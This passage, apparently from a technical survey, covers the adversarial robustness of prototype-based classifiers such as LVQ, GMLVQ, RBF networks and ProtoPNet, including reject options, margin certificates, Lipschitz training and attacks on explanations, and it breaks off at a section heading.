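The 2019 and 2024 attack tests on LVQ both used handwritten digits. For tabular data, the evidence comes from related work: exact results for nearest-neighbour classifiers, Yang and colleagues' noise tests, and the margin certificates for GLVQ-type models on small datasets such as breast cancer. None of this work measures how well a GMLVQ spam filter or malware detector would withstand someone trying to evade it.

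With one prototype per class, GMLVQ is a linear classifier whose weights are proportional to ΩᵀΩ(w⁺ − w⁻). If training concentrates relevance on a few features, it also concentrates these weights, and an attacker can evade the model by changing only those features. The Android detector with bounded weights avoided this problem by spreading its weights across more features. A designer of a GMLVQ detector could do the same by limiting the relevance of any one feature.

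Unequal relevance could even help if some features are harder to change than others. In the first GMLVQ example, suppose that each unit of change takes the attacker 50 units of effort in feature 1 but only 1 in feature 2. Evading the learned distance requires a change of 0.1 in feature 1, which takes 5 units of effort. Under Euclidean distance, she can change feature 2 instead, which takes about 2.5. The matrix that looked fragile therefore takes about twice as much effort to evade, because it ignores the feature that is easier to change.

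## Refusing to classify suspicious inputs

The classifiers described so far label every input, even one that lies exactly between two classes or resembles nothing in the training data. A reject option lets a classifier refuse to label an input, so that a person or a slower test can decide. It was originally meant to prevent errors on inputs that nobody had tampered with. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when to refuse, given how bad each outcome is. If a wrong label is ten times as bad as a refusal, the classifier should refuse whenever the chance of an error is above 10 per cent.

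Chow's rule needs the true probability of each class, which designers seldom know and which an attacker alters by choosing her inputs. LVQ models use distances instead. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, 2024) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for inputs that could belong to more than one class, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike anything the model has seen. A distance that detects ambiguous inputs can fail to detect novel ones.

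### Close calls and outliers

Fischer, Hammer and Wersing, in *Rejection Strategies for Learning Vector Quantization*, compared several measures of certainty in 2014. The classifier refuses an input if its certainty is below a threshold θ. One measure is the distance to the boundary and another is the distance to the nearest prototype, where a larger distance means less certainty. The third is relative similarity,

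r(x) = (d⁻ − d⁺) / (d⁻ + d⁺).

This is the GLVQ loss with its sign reversed. Since nobody knows the correct label of a new input, d⁺ here is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of any class, and d⁻ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype with a different label from that one. The value is 0 on the boundary and 1 at a prototype.

The table compares four inputs in the toy case, with prototypes at (0, 0) and (4, 0).

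| Input | Distance to nearest prototype | Hypothesis margin | Distance to boundary | Relative similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.96 |
| (1.9, 0) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| (−100, 0) | 100 | 2 | 102 | 0.04 |
| (0, 100) | 100 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.0008 |

The input (−100, 0) is far from both prototypes, yet it has the largest margin in the table and is the farthest from the boundary. A classifier that refuses only inputs near the boundary would accept it with more confidence than (0.5, 0), which is very close to a prototype. Measuring the distance to the nearest prototype identifies this outlier but is little help in detecting the ambiguous input near the boundary at (1.9, 0). A designer therefore needs both tests, or a measure such as relative similarity that is low for both kinds of input. Relative similarity falls for distant inputs because the difference between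 the squared distances grows at most in proportion to the distance, while their sum grows with its square.

On nearly all of their datasets, Fischer and colleagues got the best results by combining two thresholds, one for the distance to the boundary and one for the distance to the nearest prototype, but finding the best pair took an exhaustive search. Relative similarity did almost as well in most cases with a single threshold, while the distance to the nearest prototype did badly on its own. They suggest that the data contained fewer outliers than ambiguous points. This calls for caution in using the results to design a defence, because an attacker can produce as many outliers as she likes.

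For the boundary test, *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* divides by the squared distance between the two prototypes, whereas the exact formula divides by the distance itself. This does no harm with only two prototypes, because it rescales every value equally, but with more it can change which inputs the classifier refuses.

### One threshold or many

Using a single threshold for the whole input space is justified only if a given certainty value means the same thing everywhere. In *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2015) built an artificial dataset on which this assumption fails. Its five clusters lie in a row. The second is centred at 44 with a standard deviation of 20, and the third is centred at 85 with a standard deviation of 0.5.

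Suppose each cluster has a prototype at its centre. A point at 64 is one standard deviation from the centre of the second cluster. It is 20 from its own prototype and 21 from the next, so its relative similarity is 0.05. A point at 90 is ten standard deviations from the centre of the third cluster, but its relative similarity is 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore refuse the first point, although it is typical of its cluster, and accept the second, which is an outlier.

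Local thresholds give each prototype's cell its own cut-off. To choose them, Fischer and colleagues count the errors and correct decisions that each threshold would refuse on labelled data. The best combination may be very uneven. In their example with three cells, refusing one correct decision in each cell also refuses 9 errors, but refusing three in the last cell and none in the others refuses 25 errors. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical, so they find the best one with dynamic programming, which solves the problem cell by cell and reuses partial results. A faster greedy method, which repeatedly raises the threshold with the largest immediate gain, produced almost the same accuracy.

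Local thresholds helped simple models most. On the necklace data, they greatly improved GMLVQ and RSLVQ but made little difference to a GMLVQ variant with a separate matrix for each prototype, which can already adapt its distances to each cluster. On Coil, a set of photographs of twenty objects, GMLVQ reached 100 per cent accuracy on accepted images after refusing fewer than 10 per cent, and the variant with separate matrices did so after refusing fewer than 2 per cent.

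Fischer and colleagues also ran tests on data from 147 patients with adrenal tumours. GMLVQ with local thresholds was about as accurate at each refusal rate as an SVM with a standard reject option. The GMLVQ model stored two prototypes, while the SVM used 31 support vectors on average.

Accuracy on the accepted inputs can be a misleading target for a security filter, because malicious inputs are often rare. Suppose a detector receives 990 harmless files and 10 malicious ones. If it labels all the harmless files correctly and catches six of the malicious ones, its accuracy is 99.6 per cent. If it instead refuses to classify those six, its accuracy on the remaining files is still 99.6 per cent, but it detects no malicious files and still lets four through. Designers should therefore count refused, missed and detected malicious inputs separately.

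### A gap between the accepted regions

None of these tests involved an attacker. *Interpretable machine learning with reject option* (Brinkrolf and Hammer, 2018) connected reject options with evasion by giving an explicit bound on the smallest change to an input that alters its classification by an LVQ model with a reject option. Such a bound follows from the shape of the regions that the model accepts. *Causes of Rejects in Prototype-based Classification* (Brinkrolf, Vaquet and colleagues, 2024) describes these regions exactly for relative similarity.

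Take two prototypes at distance D from each other. The model accepts an input as belonging to the first prototype's class if r(x) ≥ θ, which is the same as

d⁺ ≤ d⁻ (1 − θ) / (1 + θ).

The input must therefore be closer to the first prototype than to the second by at least a fixed ratio. The points that satisfy such a condition form a ball. Its centre is on the line through the prototypes, a distance D(1 − θ)/(2θ) behind the first one, and its radius is D√(1 − θ²)/(2θ). The second prototype has a ball of the same size on the other side. The two centres are D/θ apart, and subtracting both radii leaves a gap of

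D (1 − √(1 − θ²)) / θ.

No change smaller than this can turn an input that the model accepts in one class into an input that it accepts in the other. In the toy case D is 4, and the accepted regions cover these parts of the line through the prototypes:

| Threshold θ | Accepted as class A | Accepted as class B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −17.8 to 1.8 | 2.2 to 21.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −4 to 1.33 | 2.67 to 8 | 1.33 |
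| 0.8 | −2 to 1 | 3 to 6 | 2 |

Without a reject option, no positive bound could hold for all inputs, because some lie right next to the boundary.

The argument extends to any number of prototypes. If an input passes the test against the nearest prototype of another class, it also passes against every more distant one. D can therefore be the smallest distance between two prototypes with different labels. For GMLVQ, the gap is measured in the learned distance and, like the margin, has to be divided by the largest factor by which Ω stretches a vector.

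The bound assumes that the model accepts the original input. If the model refuses it, an attacker may need a much smaller change. With θ = 0.8, for example, she can move an input from the boundary at (2, 0) to the edge of class B's region at (3, 0), a distance of 1.

The formula for the ball also shows that relative similarity is a crude test for outliers, because the size of the accepted region depends on the distance between the prototypes and not on the spread of the training data. If the prototypes were 40 apart instead of 4, a threshold of 0.6 would accept inputs up to 40 units behind the first prototype, even if all the training examples of its class lay within one unit of it. An additional limit on the distance to the nearest prototype would prevent this.

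### Refusing every input with a small margin

Saralajew and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a classifier should refuse every input whose hypothesis margin is ε or less. By the margin theorem, the classifier gives the same label to every input within ε of an accepted one, including the original if an attacker changed it by at most ε. The rule therefore catches every attack of at most this size that changes the label, and it needs almost no extra computation.

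The drawback of this rule is that the classifier also refuses some unmodified inputs. Saralajew and colleagues tested the rule on MNIST with their GLVQ model that uses ℓ∞ distance. With ε = 0.3, the model wrongly refused about 20 per cent of the unmodified images. Many of these were understandably borderline. Most of the refused nines, for example, were close to a prototype of a four.

Describing an accepted input as certified not to be an adversarial example is accurate only for attacks within ε that change the label. An accepted input may still contain a perturbation that did not change its label. The classifier may also have mislabelled the original input, because a wrong label can have a large margin too.

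Larger changes can defeat the rule. If the classifier labels the original correctly with margin h, and the threshold is t, an attacker needs a change of at least h + t to get a wrong label accepted, because she has to use up the original margin and then build a margin of t on the other side. In the toy case with t = 1, an attacker who starts at the prototype (0, 0), where h = 2, has to reach (3, 0). The rule doesn't limit how far she can go, and even an outlier such as (−100, 0) passes the test because its margin is 2.

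An attacker may also want the classifier to refuse an input, which may require a change of only h − t. Fischer and colleagues give the example of a driver assistance system that switches off and returns control to the driver when it is too uncertain. Someone who alters road signs could cause this repeatedly, even if the system never misreads a sign. Refusals can also delay a competitor's legitimate emails or overwhelm the people who review suspicious files. Raising the threshold makes it harder for an attacker to cause a wrong label but easier to cause a refusal.

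The same GLVQ model's certified accuracies, 93.3 per cent at ℓ∞ size 0.1 and 88.5 per cent at 0.2, give a rough idea of this trade-off. With a threshold of 0.1, the model accepts and correctly labels 93.3 per cent of the images without an attack. No change smaller than 0.2 can make it accept one of these with a wrong label, since h + t is above 0.2 for all of them. Under any change smaller than 0.1, the model still accepts and correctly labels at least 88.5 per cent of all images.

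A threshold of ε/2 protects against changes of size ε, as long as the model would have accepted the original input. The stricter threshold of ε is necessary only if the attacker can start from borderline inputs. This is realistic for a malware detector, because the attacker can write many malicious files and pick the one closest to the boundary.

### Detecting attacks is almost as hard as resisting them

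The factor of two is an instance of a general result. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022), Florian Tramèr proved that a classifier that detects all attacks of size ε can be converted into one that correctly labels inputs after attacks of size ε/2.

Suppose a classifier with a reject option accepts an input x, labels it correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. An attacker then changes x by at most ε/2 to produce z. We can label z by searching for any input within ε/2 of z that the classifier accepts and copying that input's label. The search must succeed because x itself qualifies. Any input it finds is within ε of x, so the classifier labels that input correctly.

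The conversion also works in the other direction. A classifier that resists changes of size ε/2 can be made to resist changes of size ε if it refuses any input whose label changes within ε/2 of it. If this rule accepts both an original input and a changed version at distance ε, the point halfway between them is within ε/2 of each, so all three have the same label.

Such searches may be far too slow for a deep network, and Tramèr used the theorem mainly to check published claims about detection methods. For most of the methods he examined, the reported success would have implied a classifier far more robust than any known, which made the claims hard to believe.

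The theorem also applies to prototype classifiers, since it makes no assumption about the type of model. No search is necessary for them, because the hypothesis margin already proves that the label is constant nearby. In the GLVQ example, the ordinary classifier is certain to label 93.3 per cent of images correctly after changes below 0.1. The reject option rules out accepted mistakes for the same share of images after changes below 0.2. A designer who wants to protect more images still has to train a model with larger margins.

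Tramèr's result concerns the worst possible change within a fixed distance, so a simple test may still catch crude attacks or reject inputs that are far from all known data.

### Support vector machines that can refuse

The usual reject option for an SVM relies on the score. John Platt's method converts the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve fitted to labelled data, and the classifier refuses an input if the highest probability is too low. With a linear SVM, this rejects only inputs near the boundary, because the score keeps growing with distance from it. An input as far away as (−100, 0) gets a probability close to 1.

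An RBF machine behaves differently because its kernel values shrink with distance. The earlier two-point machine, with b = 0 and γ = 0.1, gives the four inputs in the first table scores of 0.68, 0.05, 0 and 0. Rejecting every input that scores between −0.3 and 0.3 leaves only (0.5, 0), so a single threshold rejects both inputs near the decision boundary and outliers. This works only if the bias b is small.

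In 2017 Marco Melis and colleagues used this property to protect the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot, in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* A deep network converted each camera image into a vector of features, and SVMs recognised the object from them. The defended version used one RBF SVM per class and refused to classify an image if no class had a high enough score.

This made the system harder to evade but did not make it secure. Melis and colleagues distinguish two ways an attack can succeed. Some altered images end up in a region of the feature space with no training data, where the RBF machines can refuse them. Others end up among the features of another class, and no test on those features can tell them apart from genuine images of that class. The second kind was possible because the network could turn a barely visible change to an image into a large change in its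 features.

In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples* (2020), Angelo Sotgiu and colleagues extended the defence by training RBF machines on features from several layers of a network instead of only the last one. A further RBF machine combined their scores, and the system refused to classify an image if the highest combined score was too low. An image whose last-layer features resemble those of another class may still have unusual features in an earlier layer, so the attacker has to evade detection at several layers at once.

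They tested the system on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using an adaptive attack. The attacker had full knowledge of the reject option and tried to produce images that the system would both mislabel and accept. Under this attack, using several layers worked better than using only the last, although accuracy still fell as the perturbations grew. Francesco Crecchi and colleagues later made the defence faster by replacing the SVMs with RBF networks that store far fewer points.

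A test of a reject option has to use an adaptive attack, one that takes the rejection threshold into account. In the small kernel machine above, an ordinary attack that starts at (0.5, 0) can stop as soon as it crosses the boundary, after a change of 1.5, but the machine would reject the resulting input. An adaptive attack continues to about (2.57, 0), a change of 2.07, where the machine accepts the input as class B. A tester who ran only the ordinary attack would report that the reject option stops the attack completely.

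Gradient masking can make even an adaptive attack fail, because the machines best at refusing outliers have nearly flat scores far from the support vectors. Both systems were tested with attacks, and neither has a certificate of robustness. Tramèr's theorem offers a further check. If such a system appears to detect nearly all attacks of some size, its users should ask whether any known classifier is that accurate under attacks half as large.

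### Why the classifier refused

Anyone reviewing a refused input needs to know whether it was refused because it lies near the boundary between classes or because it is an outlier. A doctor might order a different test in the first case and repeat the measurement in the second. Relative similarity combines the two causes into one number, and Brinkrolf and colleagues propose a way to separate them.

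They draw a double cone between the two prototypes, with a tip at each. The cone is widest at the boundary, where its radius R equals that of the accepted balls. A refused input is a close call if it lies inside the cone and an outlier otherwise. In the toy case with θ = 0.8, R is 1.5, so (2, 1) is a close call and (2, 5) is an outlier. For an input on the first prototype's side, let a be how far it lies from that prototype in the direction of the second. The input is inside the cone if its distance from the line through the prototypes is less than 2aR/D, where D is the distance between them. The published test leaves out the division by D, so it is correct only for prototypes one unit apart.

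Brinkrolf and colleagues tested refusal on the adrenal tumour data by altering patients' records that a GMLVQ model had accepted. When they blended a benign and a malignant case in roughly equal parts, the model refused 76 to 82 per cent of the results as too close to call and almost none as outliers. When they added strong random noise to five of the 32 features, the model correctly refused most of the records as outliers but still accepted about a third.

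The learned distance probably explains why noise caused refusals mainly in the features to which GMLVQ assigned high relevance. Without the learned transformation, noise in almost any feature tended to produce outliers. If the learned matrix ignores a feature, the model cannot detect absurd values of that feature, so a test for outliers should also measure distance in the original features.

*Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* explains a rejection by finding the smallest change that would have made the model accept the input. The method minimises the sum of absolute changes, subject to the certainty reaching the threshold. This means solving a series of convex quadratic programs if certainty is measured by relative similarity, or linear programs if it is measured by distance to the boundary. In the toy case with θ = 0.6, the model rejects (0, 3), and the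 explanation is that it would have accepted the input if the second feature had been 2.31.

*Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) presents a method for explaining why a classifier refused an input. It works for any classifier with a reject option, even one whose inner workings are hidden. It creates many slightly altered copies of a refused input, records which of them the classifier also refuses, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The tree shows which features matter, or how to change the input so that the classifier accepts it.

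The explanations were tested on inputs that the classifier refused after noise was added to a random 30 per cent of their features. Across four datasets and three types of classifier, the features that the tree relied on included, on average, 18 to 58 per cent of the altered features, while the suggested changes included only 4 to 50 per cent. The suggested changes are designed to involve few features, usually about one, and undoing part of the noise is often enough to get an input accepted. An investigator therefore cannot rely on such an explanation to find everything that an attacker altered.

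Like counterfactuals for ordinary decisions, these explanations can help attackers. The method for LVQ models considers every prototype and returns the smallest change that would get the input accepted, whatever label it then receives. If an attacker's malicious file is refused just on the harmless side of the boundary, she may learn from the explanation how to get it accepted as harmless. An operator can avoid this by giving detailed explanations only to the staff who review refused inputs, and telling the sender just that the input is under review.

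## Prototype classifiers on top of deep networks

The iCub's main weakness was a vision network that greatly magnified some tiny changes to an image, and no reject option could repair that. Any classifier that works on the output of a deep network can have this problem, and most prototype classifiers for photographs work that way. Their margins don't guarantee robustness to pixel changes unless something limits how much the network magnifies a small change.

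### Why photographs need an embedding

Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of whether two photographs show the same thing. For example, shifting the row of pixels (0, 1, 0, 0), where 1 is white and 0 is black, one place to the right gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The shifted row is 1.41 away from the original in Euclidean distance, while an entirely black row is only 1 away, so a blank picture counts as more similar to the original than a slightly shifted copy does. This matters little for centred digits, but GLVQ with Euclidean distance labelled only 48.6 per cent of the CIFAR-10 photographs correctly.

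*Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual way to put a prototype classifier on top of a deep network. The network φ converts an image x into a vector φ(x), called its embedding. The prototypes are points in the embedding space, and the image gets the label of the prototype nearest to φ(x). The network and the prototypes can be trained together.

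This changes less in the network than one might expect. The squared distance from an embedding z to a prototype w is

‖z‖² − 2w·z + ‖w‖².

The first term is the same for every prototype, so it drops out of the comparison. The rest is a linear score, which is also what the last layer of an ordinary network computes. A prototype determines the constant in its score, ‖w‖², whereas an ordinary layer learns the constant separately.

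### From the embedding back to the input

Suppose the hypothesis margin certifies an image's embedding up to a radius ε. Suppose also that the network has Lipschitz constant L, so that for every perturbation δ

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

If the network stretches changes in the input by a factor of at most L, a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < ε/L moves the embedding by less than ε, and the label stays the same. A robustness radius of ε in the embedding therefore guarantees a radius of ε/L in the input. For example, with a margin of ε = 1.5 and L = 30, no perturbation shorter than 0.05 can change the label.

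Khan and colleagues prove this composition theorem, which they call "somewhat trivial", for any classifier and any pair of distances. GMLVQ is a special case in which the network is the matrix Ω, L is its largest stretch s, and the certificate is h/s. The proof uses the inequality only for changes from x shorter than ε/L, so a bound that holds near x is enough.

Computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. Multiplying the largest stretch of each layer gives an upper limit on L, but this limit is usually far too high to be useful.

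A small L is not useful by itself. As with GMLVQ's matrix, rescaling a network's outputs changes the margin and L by the same factor, so ε/L stays the same. A network that maps every image to the same embedding has L = 0 but cannot distinguish any classes. Training therefore has to keep the classes apart while limiting L.

### Training on random neighbours

Khan and colleagues try to do this with a second loss term. For each training image xᵢ they create a neighbour yᵢ by adding Gaussian noise, and they penalise the network if it moves the two embeddings too far apart:

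Σ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)‖² − L²‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²).

Here L is the designer's target, which the trained network may not reach. The total loss is the usual cross-entropy plus λ times this penalty. Each image needs only one extra pass through the network, whereas adversarial training runs an attack on every training image.

The experiments paired each of two embeddings, one trained with the penalty and one without, with three classifiers, or "heads": an ordinary linear layer, a linear SVM, and GLVQ with one prototype per class. The researchers trained each small convolutional network with the linear layer, then froze the network and fitted the other two heads, so that all three used the same embedding. The GLVQ prototypes are images that the network embeds like any other, so a user can look at them.

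The target was L = 0.032 and the weight was λ = 10 on all three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, which contains photographs from ten easily distinguished classes. The attacks were PGD and the single-step FGSM, both limited in ℓ∞, and Carlini and Wagner's Euclidean attack (C&W).

On MNIST, GLVQ with Lipschitz training kept about 53 per cent accuracy under PGD at ℓ∞ size 0.20, while every model without Lipschitz training fell to nearly zero. It kept about 81 per cent under FGSM at the same size, so testing with a single-step attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. The table compares GLVQ with and without Lipschitz training on each dataset. The last two columns describe the Lipschitz-trained network on pairs of images and noisy neighbours.

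| Dataset | Clean accuracy (without / with) | Mean C&W perturbation (without / with) | Pairs that break the constraint | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% / 98.1% | 1.57 / 2.93 | 25% | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% / 76.5% | 0.194 / 0.194 | 95% | 0.081 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% / 67.2% | 0.387 / 0.414 | 55% | 0.041 |

The gain on MNIST is large and consistent across the attacks. On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz-trained GLVQ was the most robust of the six models under FGSM and PGD, but under C&W it was no more robust than ordinary GLVQ. The small gain on Imagenette is within one standard deviation and is smaller than the attack's variation between two runs, in which the mean perturbation for the ordinary linear model changed from 0.36 to 0.46. Under PGD, the Lipschitz-trained SVM did best on Imagenette while accuracies remained substantial.

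### Why nothing here has a certificate

The theorem would make the GLVQ margin a robustness certificate if 0.032 were the network's true Lipschitz constant, but the network exceeds that value on a quarter of the sampled MNIST pairs and nearly all the CIFAR-10 pairs. Khan and colleagues therefore present their robustness results as empirical.

Increasing the weight λ from 10 to 100 reduced violations on CIFAR-10 to 40 per cent of pairs, but clean accuracy fell from 75.5 to 67.0 per cent. On Imagenette, violations fell to 13 per cent and accuracy from 66.5 to 30.7 per cent. On MNIST, violations occurred on 4 per cent of pairs, and accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

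A network with no violations on the sampled pairs would still not have a certificate, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the network stretches most, which is the direction an attacker would look for. If the MNIST network were linear, at most 16 of the 784 input directions could affect its 16 outputs. It would then have to stretch some direction at least seven times as much as it stretches random noise on average, a factor of about 0.2, which is six times the target.

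The comparison between heads is also hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues expected the SVM to benefit as much as GLVQ, since both favour large margins, but it benefited much less. They suggest that GLVQ's decision rule has a margin whereas an ordinary linear layer has none. But a linear layer also has an exact distance to its boundary in the embedding, given by the same formula as for a linear SVM. With one prototype per class, GLVQ's boundaries are flat too, so the three heads differ only in where their boundaries lie. GLVQ's may be better placed, but the attacks also used a different loss for GLVQ than for the other heads. Testing with AutoAttack, which the researchers leave to future work, would make the comparison more reliable.

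### Attacking the wrong loss

An attack that maximises a loss works properly only if that loss reflects the classifier's decision. In preliminary experiments with L = 1, Khan and colleagues mistakenly included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised. The penalty counteracted the attack, so the model appeared much more robust than it was. They warn other researchers about this, and in the published experiments they attacked only the classification loss.

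*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, April 2026), an earlier conference version, also used L = 1. It tested only FGSM and reported that GLVQ with Lipschitz training consistently outperformed the alternatives on all three datasets. The extended paper describes the experiments with the mistake only as preliminary. It also finds that targets of about 0.7 or more leave the penalty almost inactive, because ordinary training already keeps the stretch on sampled pairs below that level.

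### Certificates in a perceptual distance

Voráček and Hein avoid the need for a Lipschitz constant by measuring the attacker's changes in the embedding as well. They use LPIPS, an existing distance designed to match human judgements of image similarity. It compares the outputs that two images produce at several layers of a fixed network, AlexNet. In the version they use, the LPIPS distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, so the methods for Euclidean prototypes apply directly and give certificates in LPIPS.

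The shape of the embedding space also makes the certificates larger. At each position in each layer, the vector of outputs has a fixed length and no negative entries. In two dimensions, with length 1, all embeddings would lie on a quarter of a circle. Suppose an image is embedded at (1, 0), with the correct prototype at (0.8, 0) and the wrong one at (0.2, 0). The border between the classes is the vertical line where the first coordinate is 0.5, at a distance of 0.5 from the image. But the closest point on that line, (0.5, 0), is inside the circle, where no embedding can lie. The border meets the quarter circle at (0.5, 0.87), which is 1 away from the image, so the certificate doubles.

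The real problem has thousands of such constraints, and no practical method can describe exactly which embeddings come from images. Voráček and Hein instead compute a lower bound by searching for the best value of a single multiplier, which greatly improved their certificates.

On CIFAR-10 the classifier reached 80.3 per cent clean accuracy and 40.5 per cent certified accuracy in LPIPS. Under an attack designed for this distance, its accuracy was 70.3 per cent. A deep network that Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues had trained adversarially with LPIPS reached 71.6 per cent clean accuracy and 9.8 per cent under attack. The prototype classifier is the more robust of the two in this distance, since even its certified accuracy exceeds the network's accuracy under attack.

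That robustness did not carry over to small pixel changes. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under attacks limited in the usual norms.

| ℓ∞ size | Accuracy | ℓ2 size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 49% | 0.14 | 51% |
| 2/255 | 23% | 0.25 | 29% |
| 4/255 | 2% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 1 | 0% |

The certificates are still valid, so a change of 8/255 per pixel that alters the label of a certified image must be larger than the certified radius in LPIPS. AlexNet therefore assigns large perceptual distances to some changes that people would barely notice. An attacker can pick changes on which LPIPS and human judgement disagree, even if the two agree on ordinary distortions. Laidlaw and colleagues had observed that training against LPIPS attacks also made their networks more robust in other norms, but Voráček and Hein's classifier shows that robustness in LPIPS does not always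 bring that benefit.

### Classification by components

An ordinary prototype belongs to one class and counts only when it is close to the input. The components in the model of Saralajew and colleagues, from their 2024 paper on RBF foundations, belong to no class, and a class can count the absence of a component as evidence. The model first computes how clearly it detects each component wₖ in an input:

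dₖ = exp(−‖x − wₖ‖ / σ),

where σ controls how quickly detection fades with distance. For each class, the model learns a weight bₖ for every component, with the weights adding up to 1, and a probability rₖ that the component should be present. The class's score is

p(x) = Σ bₖ [rₖdₖ + (1 − rₖ)(1 − dₖ)].

Suppose the two components are an upper loop and a lower loop, weighted equally. An 8 requires both loops, while a 9 requires the upper loop without the lower one. If the model detects the upper loop at 0.9 and the lower at 0.2, the 9 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85 and the 8 scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

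Multiplying out the score gives

p(x) = Σ bₖ(2rₖ − 1)dₖ + Σ bₖ(1 − rₖ),

which is a weighted sum of the input's closeness to learned centres, plus a constant. The model is therefore an RBF classifier whose weights have a meaning: a negative weight marks a component that should be absent. Saralajew and colleagues show that most deep prototype networks also amount to an RBF classifier on top of an embedding, usually without such restrictions on the weights. A large weight can then let a barely similar prototype outvote a very similar one, in which case the prototype that looks most like the input does not explain the label.

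The robustness guarantee again relies on the triangle inequality. A perturbation of length e changes every distance by at most e, so it can multiply or divide each detection value by at most t = exp(e/σ). Write the correct class's lead over a rival as C + B − A, where C contains the detection terms that help the correct class, A those that help the rival, and B the constants. The worst case is then

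C/t + B − At.

The lead cannot disappear before this reaches zero, at

t = (B + √(B² + 4AC)) / (2A),

so no perturbation shorter than σ ln t changes the order of the two classes. The certificate is the smallest such length over all rivals. If each component has its own σ, the formula uses the smallest one.

For the 9 in the example, C is 0.45, B is 0.5 and A is 0.65, which gives t = 1.30 and a certificate of 0.26σ. The real distance is 0.92σ. The upper loop counts equally for both digits, so it cannot affect the comparison, but the proof allows its detection value to fall in one score while rising in the other.

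Saralajew and colleagues also use the bound as a loss. The bound is positive for a correct label and negative for a wrong one, so training can increase it up to a chosen cap. A second version of the theorem covers squared distances, and therefore also Gaussian RBF networks whose weights for each class are probabilities. For these networks, the main part of the bound is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two class scores, which resembles the losses used for probabilistic forms of LVQ.

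The table gives results for models that work directly on MNIST pixels, in per cent, with AutoAttack and certificates at Euclidean size 1.

| Model | Unmodified | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5 | 59.6 | 32.3 |
| RBF network | 92.2 | 61.9 | not available |
| Components | 87.4 | 68.1 | 0.2 |
| Components, robustness loss | 87.8 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Components, tangent distance | 95.9 | 84.5 | 0.0 |
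| Components, tangent distance, robustness loss | 91.9 | 70.8 | 1.6 |

The robustness loss raised certified accuracy from 0.2 to 15.2 per cent but lowered accuracy under attack from 68.1 to 62.8 per cent. Training with this loss made the model easier to certify but apparently no harder to evade. The model with tangent distance was the hardest to evade but had no certificates, so certified accuracy is a poor guide for choosing among these models.

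To classify photographs, Saralajew and colleagues put the components on top of a deep network. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent on 200 bird species, 93.0 per cent on car models and 93.9 per cent on pet breeds, slightly higher than the best earlier prototype networks in the comparison. A version that did not use evidence from absent components reached only 28.6 per cent on the birds.

These deep models have no guarantee for pixels because the analysis holds only in the network's embedding. The photograph models also measure similarity with a normalised inner product instead of the exponential function that the theorem covers. The researchers tried exponential detection on deep networks but could not train it reliably. They ran their attacks only on the models that work directly on pixels.

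### Networks that point to parts of an image

The best-known deep prototype network is ProtoPNet, which Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019. It compares patches of an image's embedding with learned prototypes of parts, such as a beak or a wing, and adds up the similarities to label the image. To explain a decision, it shows the matching patch next to the training image that the prototype came from.

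ProtoPNet's predicted labels are as easy to change as those of other deep networks. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) attacked ProtoPNet on photographs of cars, using three embedding networks. Clean accuracy was between 84 and 89 per cent, and the strongest ℓ∞ attacks reduced it to under 4 per cent in every case. The study's defence, which trains the features of different classes to lie far apart, sometimes matched adversarial training.

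Some researchers hoped that such models would be safer because an attacker would have to produce a convincing explanation as well as a wrong label. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested a newer part-prototype model on images of ballots, with an attacker who could not see the model's parameters. Judged by accuracy alone, the model was as vulnerable as ordinary ones. Having to produce a convincing explanation hinders an attacker only if someone checks the explanation, and there may be no opportunity to do so when ballots are counted automatically.

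The explanations are also open to attack. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) attacked a network with 15 prototypes of handwritten digits, using PGD with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3. One altered image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0. Before the attack, digits were closer to prototypes of their own class than to those of other classes, but afterwards the distances to both groups were almost the same.

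*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) made small changes to bird photographs that caused ProtoPNet to find a prototype at an arbitrary place in the image, such as a head prototype on the bird's stomach. Adversarial training made this harder but reduced accuracy considerably. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) measured the share of test images in which a prototype still matches the same part of the object after noise or an attack. An ordinary robustness test would miss such failures, because the label can stay correct while the explanation changes. The review *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) reports that ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, gave more stable explanations than ProtoPNet on transformed images.

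### Car prototypes for birds

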